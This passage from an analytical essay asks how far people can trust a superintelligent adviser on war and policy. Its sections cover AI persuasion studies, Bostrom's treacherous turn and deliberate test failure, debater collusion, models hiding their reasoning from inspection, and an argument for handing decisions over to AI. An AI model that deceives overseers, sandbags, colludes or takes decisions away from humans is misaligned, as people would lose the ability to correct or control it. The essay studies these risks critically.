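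In a fourth study, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had made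 things up.

Being convinced of a claim is evidence that it's true only if you would have been less likely to be convinced if it were false. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose the system would win you over 48% of the time whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. Being convinced would then multiply your odds that the claim is true by 0.48 / 0.48 = 1, so you should be exactly as confident in it as you were before. If a clumsy human adviser would convince you 30% of the time when right and 10% of the time when wrong, being convinced by him would triple your odds, which makes his success better evidence than the AI's.

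Hackenburg's team could not measure this ratio, because most policy proposals aren't simply true or false. But they note that in other studies AI persuaded people both to give up conspiracy theories and to adopt them. Carro and colleagues came closer to a direct test. In one experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one of two statements, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one. People picked the true statement 51% of the time before hearing the adviser and 49% afterwards.

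The system's choice of side can still be good evidence. Suppose a minister is 10% confident that ceding the province is right. If the system is honest and 95% accurate, its advice to cede should raise her confidence to 68% before she reads its argument. If she then talks to it for an hour, finds it very convincing and moves to 90%, she has probably counted the same evidence twice. She is justified in going above 68% only if she checked something during that hour that could have turned out differently.

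When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI may also have less effect on a minister, who would have advisers to argue the other side, than on the study's listeners, who were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The finding about volume suggests a precaution: asking the system for one page with few claims and taking a week to check them. But a superintelligence might not need volume if it could work out which single claim would persuade a particular minister.

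### Danaher's comparison with belief in God

If the general says that giving up a province to an invader is obviously bad advice, a defender of the system can reply that its reasons may be beyond his understanding. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher examines a similar reply in the philosophy of religion and finds a reversed form of it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

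The religious version responds to an old argument against God's existence. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. The argument infers that some suffering probably has no purpose, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They argue that people have no good reason to think the goods and evils they know about are representative of all goods and evils, so God may know of a greater good that requires the deer's death.

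Sceptical theists deny that apparent evil shows real evil, and Bostrom makes a similar argument about apparent goodness in an AI. His critics suggest testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it once it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answers that an AI with hostile aims could recognise the tests and behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he calls a treacherous turn. It might even fail some tests deliberately to seem less capable than it was.

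Someone who accepted that a superintelligent adviser's advice might be wise even when it seems terrible, and that its years of good conduct might be a trick, would have no way to tell whether to trust it. Critics of sceptical theism call this kind of result moral paralysis. A person who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree should want to call an ambulance, but a consistent sceptical theist can't rule out that the suffering serves some greater good.

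Danaher sees two possible lessons and doesn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd, because it would have us suspect that a self-driving car is already hiding its true intelligence, which is like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has. The other is that Bostrom is right, and people should be even more worried than he is and stop developing AI altogether.

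The comparison with the sun seems weak, since the sun can't plan to mislead anyone. The self-driving car is a better objection, but it mostly shows that suspicion should depend on what a system can do. Engineers have good evidence that a car can't carry out a long deception, but they would have no such evidence about a superintelligence.

When advice looks bad, that is still some evidence that it is bad, provided a good adviser would give such advice less often than a bad one. Similarly, good conduct is some evidence of good intentions if a well-meaning system would show it more often than an ill-meaning one. But Danaher's comparison does rule out appealing to human ignorance selectively. If the system's defender tells the general that people can't recognise good advice when it looks bad, the defender can't also cite advice that looked good to people as proof of the system's good intentions.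 Scored forecasts avoid this problem, since anyone can see whether the front line moved, but they are evidence of the system's skill, which was never in doubt, rather than of its intentions.

### Track records and checkable claims

A record of honest advice is most useful for detecting faults that show up every day. A system that flatters people will do so on small matters too, and scoring its advice will reveal this. The record is much less useful for detecting a system that gives honest advice while it waits for the right occasion to deceive.

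Suppose you start with a 10% suspicion that the system is dishonest, and it then gives 1,000 pieces of advice that all prove honest. If a dishonest system would lie one time in 100, it would have about a 0.004% chance of such a clean record, and your suspicion would fall almost to zero. If it would lie one time in 1,000, the chance would be 37%, and your suspicion would fall to about 4%. If it would lie only when the lie could decide a war, and none of this advice could, its record would look exactly like an honest system's, and your suspicion would stay at 10%. A more capable system could better judge which occasions were worth waiting for.

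The government could instead check parts of the argument. The system's advice about the war may depend on how many shells the neighbour makes or how often similar ceasefires have failed, and people can look these up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when such checking works. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

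Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and found that the critic helped in three, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, which the judge could then work through. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to report the objection without testing it. These differences may explain when a critic helps, but the researchers acknowledge that the explanation is tentative with only five pairs.

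A minister who only notes that "experts disagree" is making the same mistake as those judges. Her job is also harder than theirs, because no one can test a ceasefire in advance the way they can test a program. As the system's reasoning gets further ahead of people's, they will be able to check a smaller share of the claims in its argument. The system also chooses which true claims to mention, so every fact it states could be correct while the overall impression is false.

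### Debate between systems

A rival system could point out what the first one left out. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Carro's team found that people judged statements more accurately after a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one. The share who picked the true statement rose from 41% to 58%. The single adviser had produced no improvement, but the debate group started about ten points lower than the adviser's group, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss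 the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

The verdict of a panel that is right 65% of the time on questions with two possible answers is weak evidence. If you thought there was a 10% chance that ceding the province was best, and the panel concluded that it was, the verdict would multiply your odds by 65/35 and raise your estimate to only about 17%.

Style can also sway the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Jargon, padding and similar tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers told the debaters to stick to the facts of the story, so checking facts would not have removed the effect.

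AI judges aren't clearly better than human ones. In Carro's study, debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to become less accurate, but the drop could have been due to chance.

Debate may help more during training. When Kenton's team added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the team rewarded the model directly for correct answers. But the critic's objections had to be kept short, because the judge favoured longer arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic learned to write very long objections and won almost every time.

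The judge in that experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it wasn't far behind the model it was judging. A cabinet would be much further behind a superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that debate would succeed as oversight only 52% of the time when the system is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, and less often with stronger systems. In chess, which uses Elo for ratings, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 91% of the points.

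### A second system

Another weakness of debate between two copies of one model is that they may share the same aims. A government could instead consult a system from a different developer. Suppose two systems never make mistakes, and each has an independent 10% chance of insincerely favouring the ceasefire. The chance that both are insincere is 1%, so if both advise ceding the province, your credence can rise to 92% instead of 53%.

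The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the two systems being independent. Suppose half of each system's 10% chance of being insincere comes from a shared cause, such as similar training data or the same method of rewarding approval. The chance that both are insincere is then about 5.3%, and their agreement raises your confidence only to 68%.

A little evidence suggests that mixing models from different developers helps. When Carro's team had seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels of different models improved from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one in the uniform panels, but more likely to abandon a wrong one in the mixed panels. However, the researchers also gave the mixed panels' judges different invented personalities,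 so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

These judges had no reason to deceive anyone. But two superintelligent systems might both gain from the same lie, and each might be able to predict what the other would say without communicating. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters could collude against the judge. Using systems from different developers makes this less likely, but only a few companies can build the most capable models.

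### Looking inside the model

Every check so far relies on systems' statements. Researchers could also examine the calculations inside a model for signs that its reported conclusion differs from the one it reached. Even an imperfect method could be very valuable, because it would address insincerity directly.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of insincere advice and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest advice. If it raises no alarm, a 10% chance that the advice is insincere falls to about 1.2%. An infallible system's advice could then raise your confidence in its conclusion to 91%, compared with 53% without the detector. If the detector catches only half of insincere advice, the 91% drops to 67%.

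People need examples of insincere advice to test which of these detectors they have. They can get examples by ordering today's models to lie, but a superintelligence with its own aims might produce its advice quite differently. Danaher quotes Bostrom's further worry that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that people might be watching its internal workings and "adjust its thinking accordingly". Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it learns to hide the thought. To catch that moment, researchers would have to be watching while the system was still too weak to notice them.

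## Values and the right to decide

Suppose researchers can confirm that the system is honest, and its figures are as accurate as possible. The minister still has to decide whether a 15% chance of regaining the province is worth 60,000 deaths, and the council still has to choose between newcomers and current tenants. The system may already have made some of these choices, because many technical figures depend on value judgments.

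### What a discount rate assumes

Economists usually count money in the future as worth less than money today. At a discount rate of r, damage of $1 million in 100 years counts today as

$1,000,000 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰

Damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, but only about $15,000 at 4.3%. The two rates come from a dispute between economists about climate change. Nicholas Stern of Britain, who used the lower rate, called for large early cuts in emissions in a 2006 review for the British government. William Nordhaus of the United States, who used the higher one, wanted a slower start. A sea wall that costs $100,000 now and would prevent the damage is well worth building at Stern's rate but a waste of money at Nordhaus's.

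Economists often work out the rate from three numbers:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is how fast people get richer each year, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as they get richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. δ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, however rich they are. Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, that gives a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used about 1.5% for δ and 2 for η, which gives 4.3% with growth of 1.4%. Changing only Stern's δ to 1.5% would cut the $249,000 to about $63,000.

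A superintelligence could forecast growth better than people do, but it could not determine from data how much suffering in a hundred years should matter compared with suffering now. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns people get on investments. A good argument for this is that the $100,000, invested at 4.3% instead of spent on the wall, would grow to about $6.7 million in 100 years, enough to pay for the damage several times over. But that helps the victims only if someone actually invests the money and gives them the proceeds.

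The choice of η also affects whether ending the rent cap counts as a net gain. Suppose ending it is worth $300 million to newcomers and costs the tenants who have to move $200 million. A system that adds up dollars will report a net gain of $100 million. But if the newcomers are twice as rich as those tenants and η is 1, each dollar the tenants lose counts twice as much as a dollar the newcomers gain, so the loss outweighs the gain. An honest system could give the council either result from the same data, so the council should ask which η it used.

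Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar choice about superintelligence. They want its benefits to reach their full size eventually, but also to arrive soon enough for people alive now to enjoy them, and they say the balance depends on a person's values. Someone who hopes the technology will save her life has a reason to want it quickly, and someone who cares only about distant generations doesn't have that reason.

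### Whose deaths to count

In the war case, the system's estimate of 60,000 deaths covers only the additional people the country would lose by fighting on, and leaves out the neighbour's losses. A 15% chance of freeing 900,000 people equals an average of 135,000 people freed, or a little over two for each of those deaths. If another 90,000 people would die on the other side, and the minister counts both sides' deaths equally, the ratio falls to less than one.

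Commanders face this choice too. Suppose an army can take a town by bombing it, which would kill 100 of its own soldiers and 900 foreign civilians, or by fighting from house to house, which would kill 400 soldiers and 300 civilians. House-to-house fighting would kill 300 more soldiers but 600 fewer civilians. A commander who thinks one of his soldiers' lives counts for more than two foreign civilians' lives will bomb the town, and one who counts them equally won't. A perfect forecast of the deaths would not prove either commander wrong.

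Philosophers disagree about this as much as commanders do. In 2005, Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that a state fighting terrorists should put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians it doesn't govern. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with the enemy's civilians as they would with their own. Jewish Journal's *The Dangerous Moral Aestheticism of Israel's War Critics* quotes Walzer as writing that even an army that accepts "morally necessary risks" will kill large numbers of civilians in Gaza. He still has to decide how many soldiers' lives an army should risk to protect civilians, and accurate forecasts make that question harder to avoid.

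### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

A minister who can't decide how to weigh these lives might ask the system. If she adopts its answer because the system gave it, she is practising moral deference. Most people find this stranger than deferring about facts. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Nobody minds if he takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but if he takes her word that eating them is wrong, without hearing any reasons, he seems to have avoided a question he should have thought about himself.

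Hills thinks he lacks moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do both in similar cases. People can't usually learn these abilities by being told an answer, just as they can't learn to ride a bicycle from a description.

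This matters in practice because a minister who cedes the province only because the system called it right won't know what to do if the neighbour demands a second province and the system is unavailable. Hills also thinks the minister deserves less credit for the decision. Kant said that a shopkeeper's giving correct change has moral worth if he does it out of duty, but not if he does it out of self-interest. Hills thinks a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right also falls short, because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks moral advice can give people good reasons to act, just as a doctor's recommendation gives a patient who knows no pharmacology a good reason to take a medicine.

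Hills admits that people who judge badly may do better to follow someone else's judgment. She compares them to people who can't stop after one glass of wine and so shouldn't try to imitate a moderate drinker. A cabinet exhausted by three years of war might also do better to defer.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that nothing is wrong with moral deference in itself, and that people do it all the time when they ask for advice. In one of her examples, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They already know that the parents would agree, but they want the friend's judgement about fairness because their own interests may bias them. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading an X-ray because both take practice, and some people's lives give them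 more practice at recognising unfairness than others.

She thinks the disturbing examples have other faults. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Taking a friend's word about eating meat is a problem because the question is so controversial that the friend is unlikely to be a reliable guide.

The philosopher David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that deference is sometimes a duty because people should, other things being equal, minimise their risk of doing wrong. If the minister would choose wrongly 30% of the time and the system only 5% of the time, her risk would be six times as high if she relied on herself. Enoch argues that deference seems odd because it lacks the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. A good person is upset by what will happen to the people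 in the province, but from a machine's verdict she learns only that something wrong may occur.

Harman (2015) denies that people's moral uncertainty changes what they should do. If it did, she argues, people who did terrible things because they sincerely held a false moral view would be blameless, and they aren't. On her view, a minister who made a wrong decision on the system's advice would have acted wrongly, however reliable the system had been. That is a serious objection to Enoch's premise, but it doesn't help a minister find out which decision is right, and asking a better judge might still be the best way to do that.

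These replies support deferring to the system only if it is a better judge. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no better placed than you are. If so, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser is clearly superior. That is hard to establish, because although the system's forecasts can be checked against events using a Brier score, no later event will show whether ceding the province was right. People also disagree about which humans are moral experts. Enoch, in *How Not To Intervene In Public Discourse*, criticised a letter about the war in Gaza whose signatories described themselves as academics who spend their lives thinking about such events. The signatories included Jeff McMahan, a leading moral philosopher of war.

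### Whether there are moral facts to know

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks the oddness of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such facts exist and some are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer. It doesn't, and McGrath takes this as some evidence against realism.

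If moral realism is true, a superintelligence could know that it is permissible to cede the province even if every citizen thinks it isn't. If moral truth is relative to each person, or moral judgements only express attitudes, people seem to have no reason to adopt the system's judgements. Hills warns against relying on this argument, because many philosophers who reject realism still want to speak of moral truth and moral knowledge, and they have to explain why people can't pass that knowledge on.

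The system could also be useful even if there are no moral facts. Suppose the citizen who holds that a state may never hand its own people to an occupier also approves of an old treaty in which her country gave up a valley to end a war. The system could point out that these views conflict and ask her what makes the cases different. She might change her mind about the province or decide that the old treaty was wrong. Either way, she would be applying her own values more carefully than before.

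*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) contrasts AI that makes moral judgements for people with AI that helps them deliberate. The first kind requires someone to choose which moral theory it uses, and people's own moral abilities may waste away. With the second, users can supply their own principles, so nobody has to choose a theory for everyone, but some users will supply terrible ones. Hills's objection is also weaker against the second kind, because *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from others when they work through a question together.

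However, people may defer even when they think they are only listening to reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a moral dilemma changed people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument, and that attributing the advice to a moral adviser instead of ChatGPT made no difference. The study concludes that people follow the advice because the dilemma is hard, not because the argument is good. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice with reasons influenced people about as much as pressure from other people did, while advice without reasons influenced them less. Both studies give a minister reason to write down how she weighs the lives before she asks the system.

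### Why being right may not be enough

Even a system that weighed values perfectly might have no right to be obeyed. Legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, is distinct from being correct. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she can't perform it if the patient refuses.

Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, which inspired the idea of preemption in belief, is the best-known account of how superior judgement could support a right to rule. Raz argued in a 1986 book that an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands. It has authority over them if they would follow those reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves. So a government's rules on drug safety may have authority over most people but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the officials.

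A superintelligence would pass Raz's test on many questions. Residents who want to escape a flood will do better to take the route it orders than to choose their own. The rent cap is harder because Raz thinks people can have reasons they don't recognise. If present tenants ought to care more about newcomers, a system that made them act accordingly would help them follow their own reasons, even though they would strongly object. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. A nation's decision to give up part of its territory may be another, and someone who thinks so can accept Raz's theory and still deny the system authority over the ceasefire.

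In a 2008 book, David Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He argues that authority over people needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. For example, people who score well on a test of political knowledge may share a bias that the test doesn't detect. Estlund prefers democracy because he thinks that it makes better decisions than chance would and that people can accept it without first agreeing on who is wise.

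A superintelligence with a long public record might meet Estlund's standard for forecasts, since a general and a pacifist can both accept a Brier score as a measure of accuracy. It would not meet the standard for weighing harm to soldiers against harm to civilians, because no score for that is acceptable to both. Estlund's argument therefore allows people to give the system great influence over their factual judgments without letting it make the decision.

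The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks democracies give too much power to people who don't know what they are doing. In a 2016 book, he compares voters to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The defendant would have a right to complain, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be ruled by an incompetent electorate. He suggests trying epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, if it works better than democracy. His answer to Estlund is that he claims only that incompetence can take away a right to rule, not that knowledge gives anyone that right.

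One of his proposals would suit a superintelligence well. Everyone votes, takes a test of basic political knowledge, and records details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and the government follows that estimate. In the economic case, a system might calculate that residents would end the cap if they knew its effects. This respects residents' values better than asking experts for their own preferences, but it assumes that well-informed people differ from others only in what they know. If homeowners know more about housing policy than tenants do, the estimate may give tenants some of the homeowners' preferences. A superintelligence could reduce this error by correcting for more differences, but nobody could check the result without informing the whole public and asking again.

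Brennan's principle also rules out less than it seems to. If the public decided how much weight to give lives and territory, and took its forecasts from the system, it would no longer be ignorant about the facts. The public might still be selfish or cruel, but experts can be too.

In 2016, John Danaher argued that a legitimate public decision needs a process that people can take part in and understand. He worried that rule by algorithms, which he calls algocracy, could prevent people from doing either, even if the decisions were excellent. He considered limiting the use of algorithms, making them easier to understand, and improving people's ability to follow them, but doubted that any of these would fully solve the problem.

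Ordinary government is hard to follow too. Few citizens could explain how their central bank sets interest rates, but some economists outside the bank can, and they can tell the public when they think it is wrong. There might be nobody who could check a superintelligence's advice this way. It could give citizens a simple explanation, but they still couldn't follow the calculation behind the advice. Danaher's objection is strongest when the system decides. If the council decides, residents can at least ask councillors why they put newcomers ahead of tenants, and vote them out if they dislike the answer.

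### The case for handing over decisions

In an essay, Bentham's Bulldog defends a "handoff", in which people give AI the power to make most high-stakes decisions. The argument has three main premises. AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution didn't. It could also be far more intelligent. And when technology is changing very fast, it could make decisions that people couldn't make in time.

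The essay argues that these systems should reason about ethics and change their values as they learn, rather than preserve present human values. Every past society made terrible moral errors, so ours is probably making some too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that neglecting the suffering of wild animals may be one, and doubts that people would do much about that suffering even if a superintelligence told them it was important.

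The author expects such systems to produce a nearly ideal world if there are moral facts. If there aren't, the systems should find a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection, with each view represented as if in a parliament. The author guesses that this compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the ideal, and that a world run by people would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

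By these guesses, a world run by people would be worth less than 1% of the ideal. If a failed handoff to AI were worth nothing, a 1% chance of the ideal would then be better than the certainty of human rule. But a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing, and even a small chance that AI would fill the universe with suffering could outweigh a good chance of the ideal. The essay sets six conditions for a handoff rather than recommending such a gamble. Waiting for them would lose little if most of what is at stake lies in the distant future.

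| Condition | What the AI must show |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, from its behaviour or from study of its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth and better philosophy than the best people produce |
| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising its values |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
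| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it gets, and immense superiority before it gets most of them |
| Testing | A record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company, and a period of advising people on large ones |

Philosophical aptitude is the hardest to check. The essay suggests surveying philosophers and designing tests, but philosophers disagree about the answers. It leaves how to make AI good at philosophy to a follow-up essay, which proposes relying on ways of reasoning that work in fields where people can check the results. A reader replied on the site of Forethought, the research organisation that published both essays, that ethics may require different ways of reasoning, an objection the follow-up acknowledges. If so, a system could forecast very well but reason poorly about ethics, and people couldn't detect this from its forecasts.

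Another reply on Forethought's site questions whether AI can appreciate what is at stake in a moral decision if it has no body and faces no risk of extinction. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument recommends a handoff only if people have guarantees that AI can reason well about morality. Sliwa gives the reader's worry some support in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, arguing that first-hand experience is important for moral understanding and that Hills's list of abilities leaves this out. It is unclear how much a system could learn about losing a home from the accounts of millions of people who have lost theirs.

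### Would a handoff take away people's rights?

Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity. The first is that keeping people in charge might disenfranchise far more beings. Most future minds may be digital, and people may give them no rights. If digital minds could vote, they would eventually outnumber human voters, and ordinary democratic principles would then lead to a handoff. This argument depends on digital minds being conscious and numerous. One reader on Forethought's site thinks people might build a few very large minds instead.

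The essay also offers a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. This would answer much of the objection. Under it, someone could accept the whole argument for a handoff and still let the minister and the council decide about the ceasefire and the rent cap.

The last answer is that good decisions may matter more than who makes them. Bentham's Bulldog notes that children can't vote and that nobody wants the uninformed public to choose which cancer treatments to develop. Brennan would largely agree, but neither example answers Estlund's objection. Children get the vote when they grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment that experts have developed. If people permanently handed decisions to a superintelligent system, they could not expect to get a vote later and would have no right to refuse what it decided.

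Some people might also dislike the values the AI arrived at. The essay compares them to someone about to drink a liquid she doesn't know is poisoned. She has a reason not to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew more. The essay argues that people likewise have a reason to want what they would want after ideal reflection. But learning about the poison doesn't change her goal of staying alive. The citizen who accepts every figure about the war and still refuses to cede the province isn't missing a fact like that, so reflection might have to change what she most cares about. That change would be an improvement if there are moral facts and the AI has found them. Otherwise it is hard to see why she should give up her values for the AI's.

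### A human veto

People could let the system decide but keep the power to overrule it. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the greatest chess players in history. If the beginner used his veto whenever he disagreed, Carlsen would play worse. Likewise, decisions would get worse if a person who is right 70% of the time overruled a system that is right 95% of the time whenever they disagreed.

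The chess comparison assumes a shared goal, since Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but the citizen and the system may want different things. She might use her veto because she cares more than the system does about the people in the province, in which case her veto isn't a mistake about how to reach a shared goal.

A veto can also protect people against a system that turns out to have hidden aims. Suppose people with a veto reject good advice in one decision out of ten and lose 1 unit of benefit each time, or 100 units over 1,000 decisions. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the system has hidden aims and will at some point do 50,000 units of harm, which people would use the veto to prevent half the time. The veto then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 50,000 = 250 units of harm on average, which is more than the 100 units lost. If people would prevent the harm only one time in five,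 the average falls to 100 units, equal to the loss. The value of the veto therefore depends on how likely people are to recognise the harmful decision.

### Who controls the system

A reader on Forethought's site makes what may be the best objection to the handoff, which is that companies and states can rewrite an AI system in ways nobody can rewrite a person. If AI ran every institution, whoever gained access to it would control all of them at once. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a system controlled by a corporation or a state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and the essay supports a handoff only to systems that are. The reader answers that someone could build a virtuous system to encourage the handoff and seize control of it later. This seems right, because a system's virtue when it takes power doesn't protect it from people who can change it afterwards.

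As safeguards, the essay suggests that governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, and could create a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. But a legal process may not be enough. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices, and those people can refuse. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, every state could become like that.

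Bentham's Bulldog compares a handoff to electing representatives. But voters can remove a representative, and the police and the army will usually enforce the result. After a handoff, AI might run both forces. People could then take power back only if the AI let them, so the legal process meant to protect them if the AI lost its goodwill would itself depend on that goodwill.

One could defend the essay by pointing out that Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe AI that serves profit or a state's own power, while the essay proposes morally scrupulous AI. But their argument also concerns how AI gains power. A state or company that waits for all six conditions may fall behind one that doesn't. Competition could therefore lead to a handoff before anyone has shown that the systems are virtuous.

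Refusing a handoff doesn't remove the danger either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote and politicians still decide, but the politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They might need more AI to review its work. A minister who signs whatever the system recommends still has the legal right to decide about the ceasefire, but she contributes nothing to the decision. To keep a real choice, she would need to know which values the recommendation depends on and what the system would recommend if she changed them.

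In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and hardly anything counteracts them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like this leave out resistance. He points out that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

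That is a fair criticism of any claim that people will inevitably lose control, including Bentham's Bulldog's view that AI will probably make most important decisions in the long run. But Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they have any effect. If they are right, people who want to be able to reverse a handoff should test the reversal process while the state still needs human soldiers and officials.

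## Acting on a disagreement

People who keep the final decision can reject good advice or follow bad advice. They already make both mistakes with human experts and with much weaker machines.

### How people take advice now

How the public responds to economists gives some idea of how it might respond to a superintelligent adviser. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the answers of 41 senior economists with those of about 1,000 American households per survey. On 19 policy questions, the share who agreed with a statement differed between the groups by 35 percentage points on average. Politics explained little of this. Among Democrats who trusted markets, whose political answers resembled the economists', the gap was still 30 points. Economists and the public differed most on the questions where economists agreed most with one another.

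The researchers then repeated three questions in another survey, but first told people that nearly all economic experts agreed with the statement.

| Statement | Agreed without hearing the experts' view | Agreed after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars | 23% | 26% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement made Americans better off on average | 46% | 51% |
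| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 42% |

With samples this size, the change on the carbon tax could be due to chance. The drop on stock prices is much too large to be chance, and it moved answers away from the experts' view.

Seventy per cent of people knew that fuel standards make cars more expensive, so ignorance alone doesn't explain their disagreement with economists about the carbon tax. When the researchers asked supporters of the standards whether they would switch to a fuel tax if the government promised to cut their other taxes to make up for it, only 17% said yes. Of the others, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts. The economists had probably assumed there would be a refund, while many of the public didn't expect one, and repeating the experts' conclusion would not have settled that difference.

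People who see a machine make one mistake may start avoiding its advice, even if it performs well overall. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) traces the idea of this "algorithm aversion" to 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, and their accuracy suffered.

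Algorithm aversion would be a particular problem for a system that forecasts wars. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of ten ceasefires a 70% chance of holding, about three will fail. A minister who loses confidence in the system after the first failure will have learned very little about its skill.

In more recent experiments, people have followed machines too readily. In *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants could earn money by making good decisions under uncertainty. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led them to follow it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information in front of them. This often harmed both them and other people.

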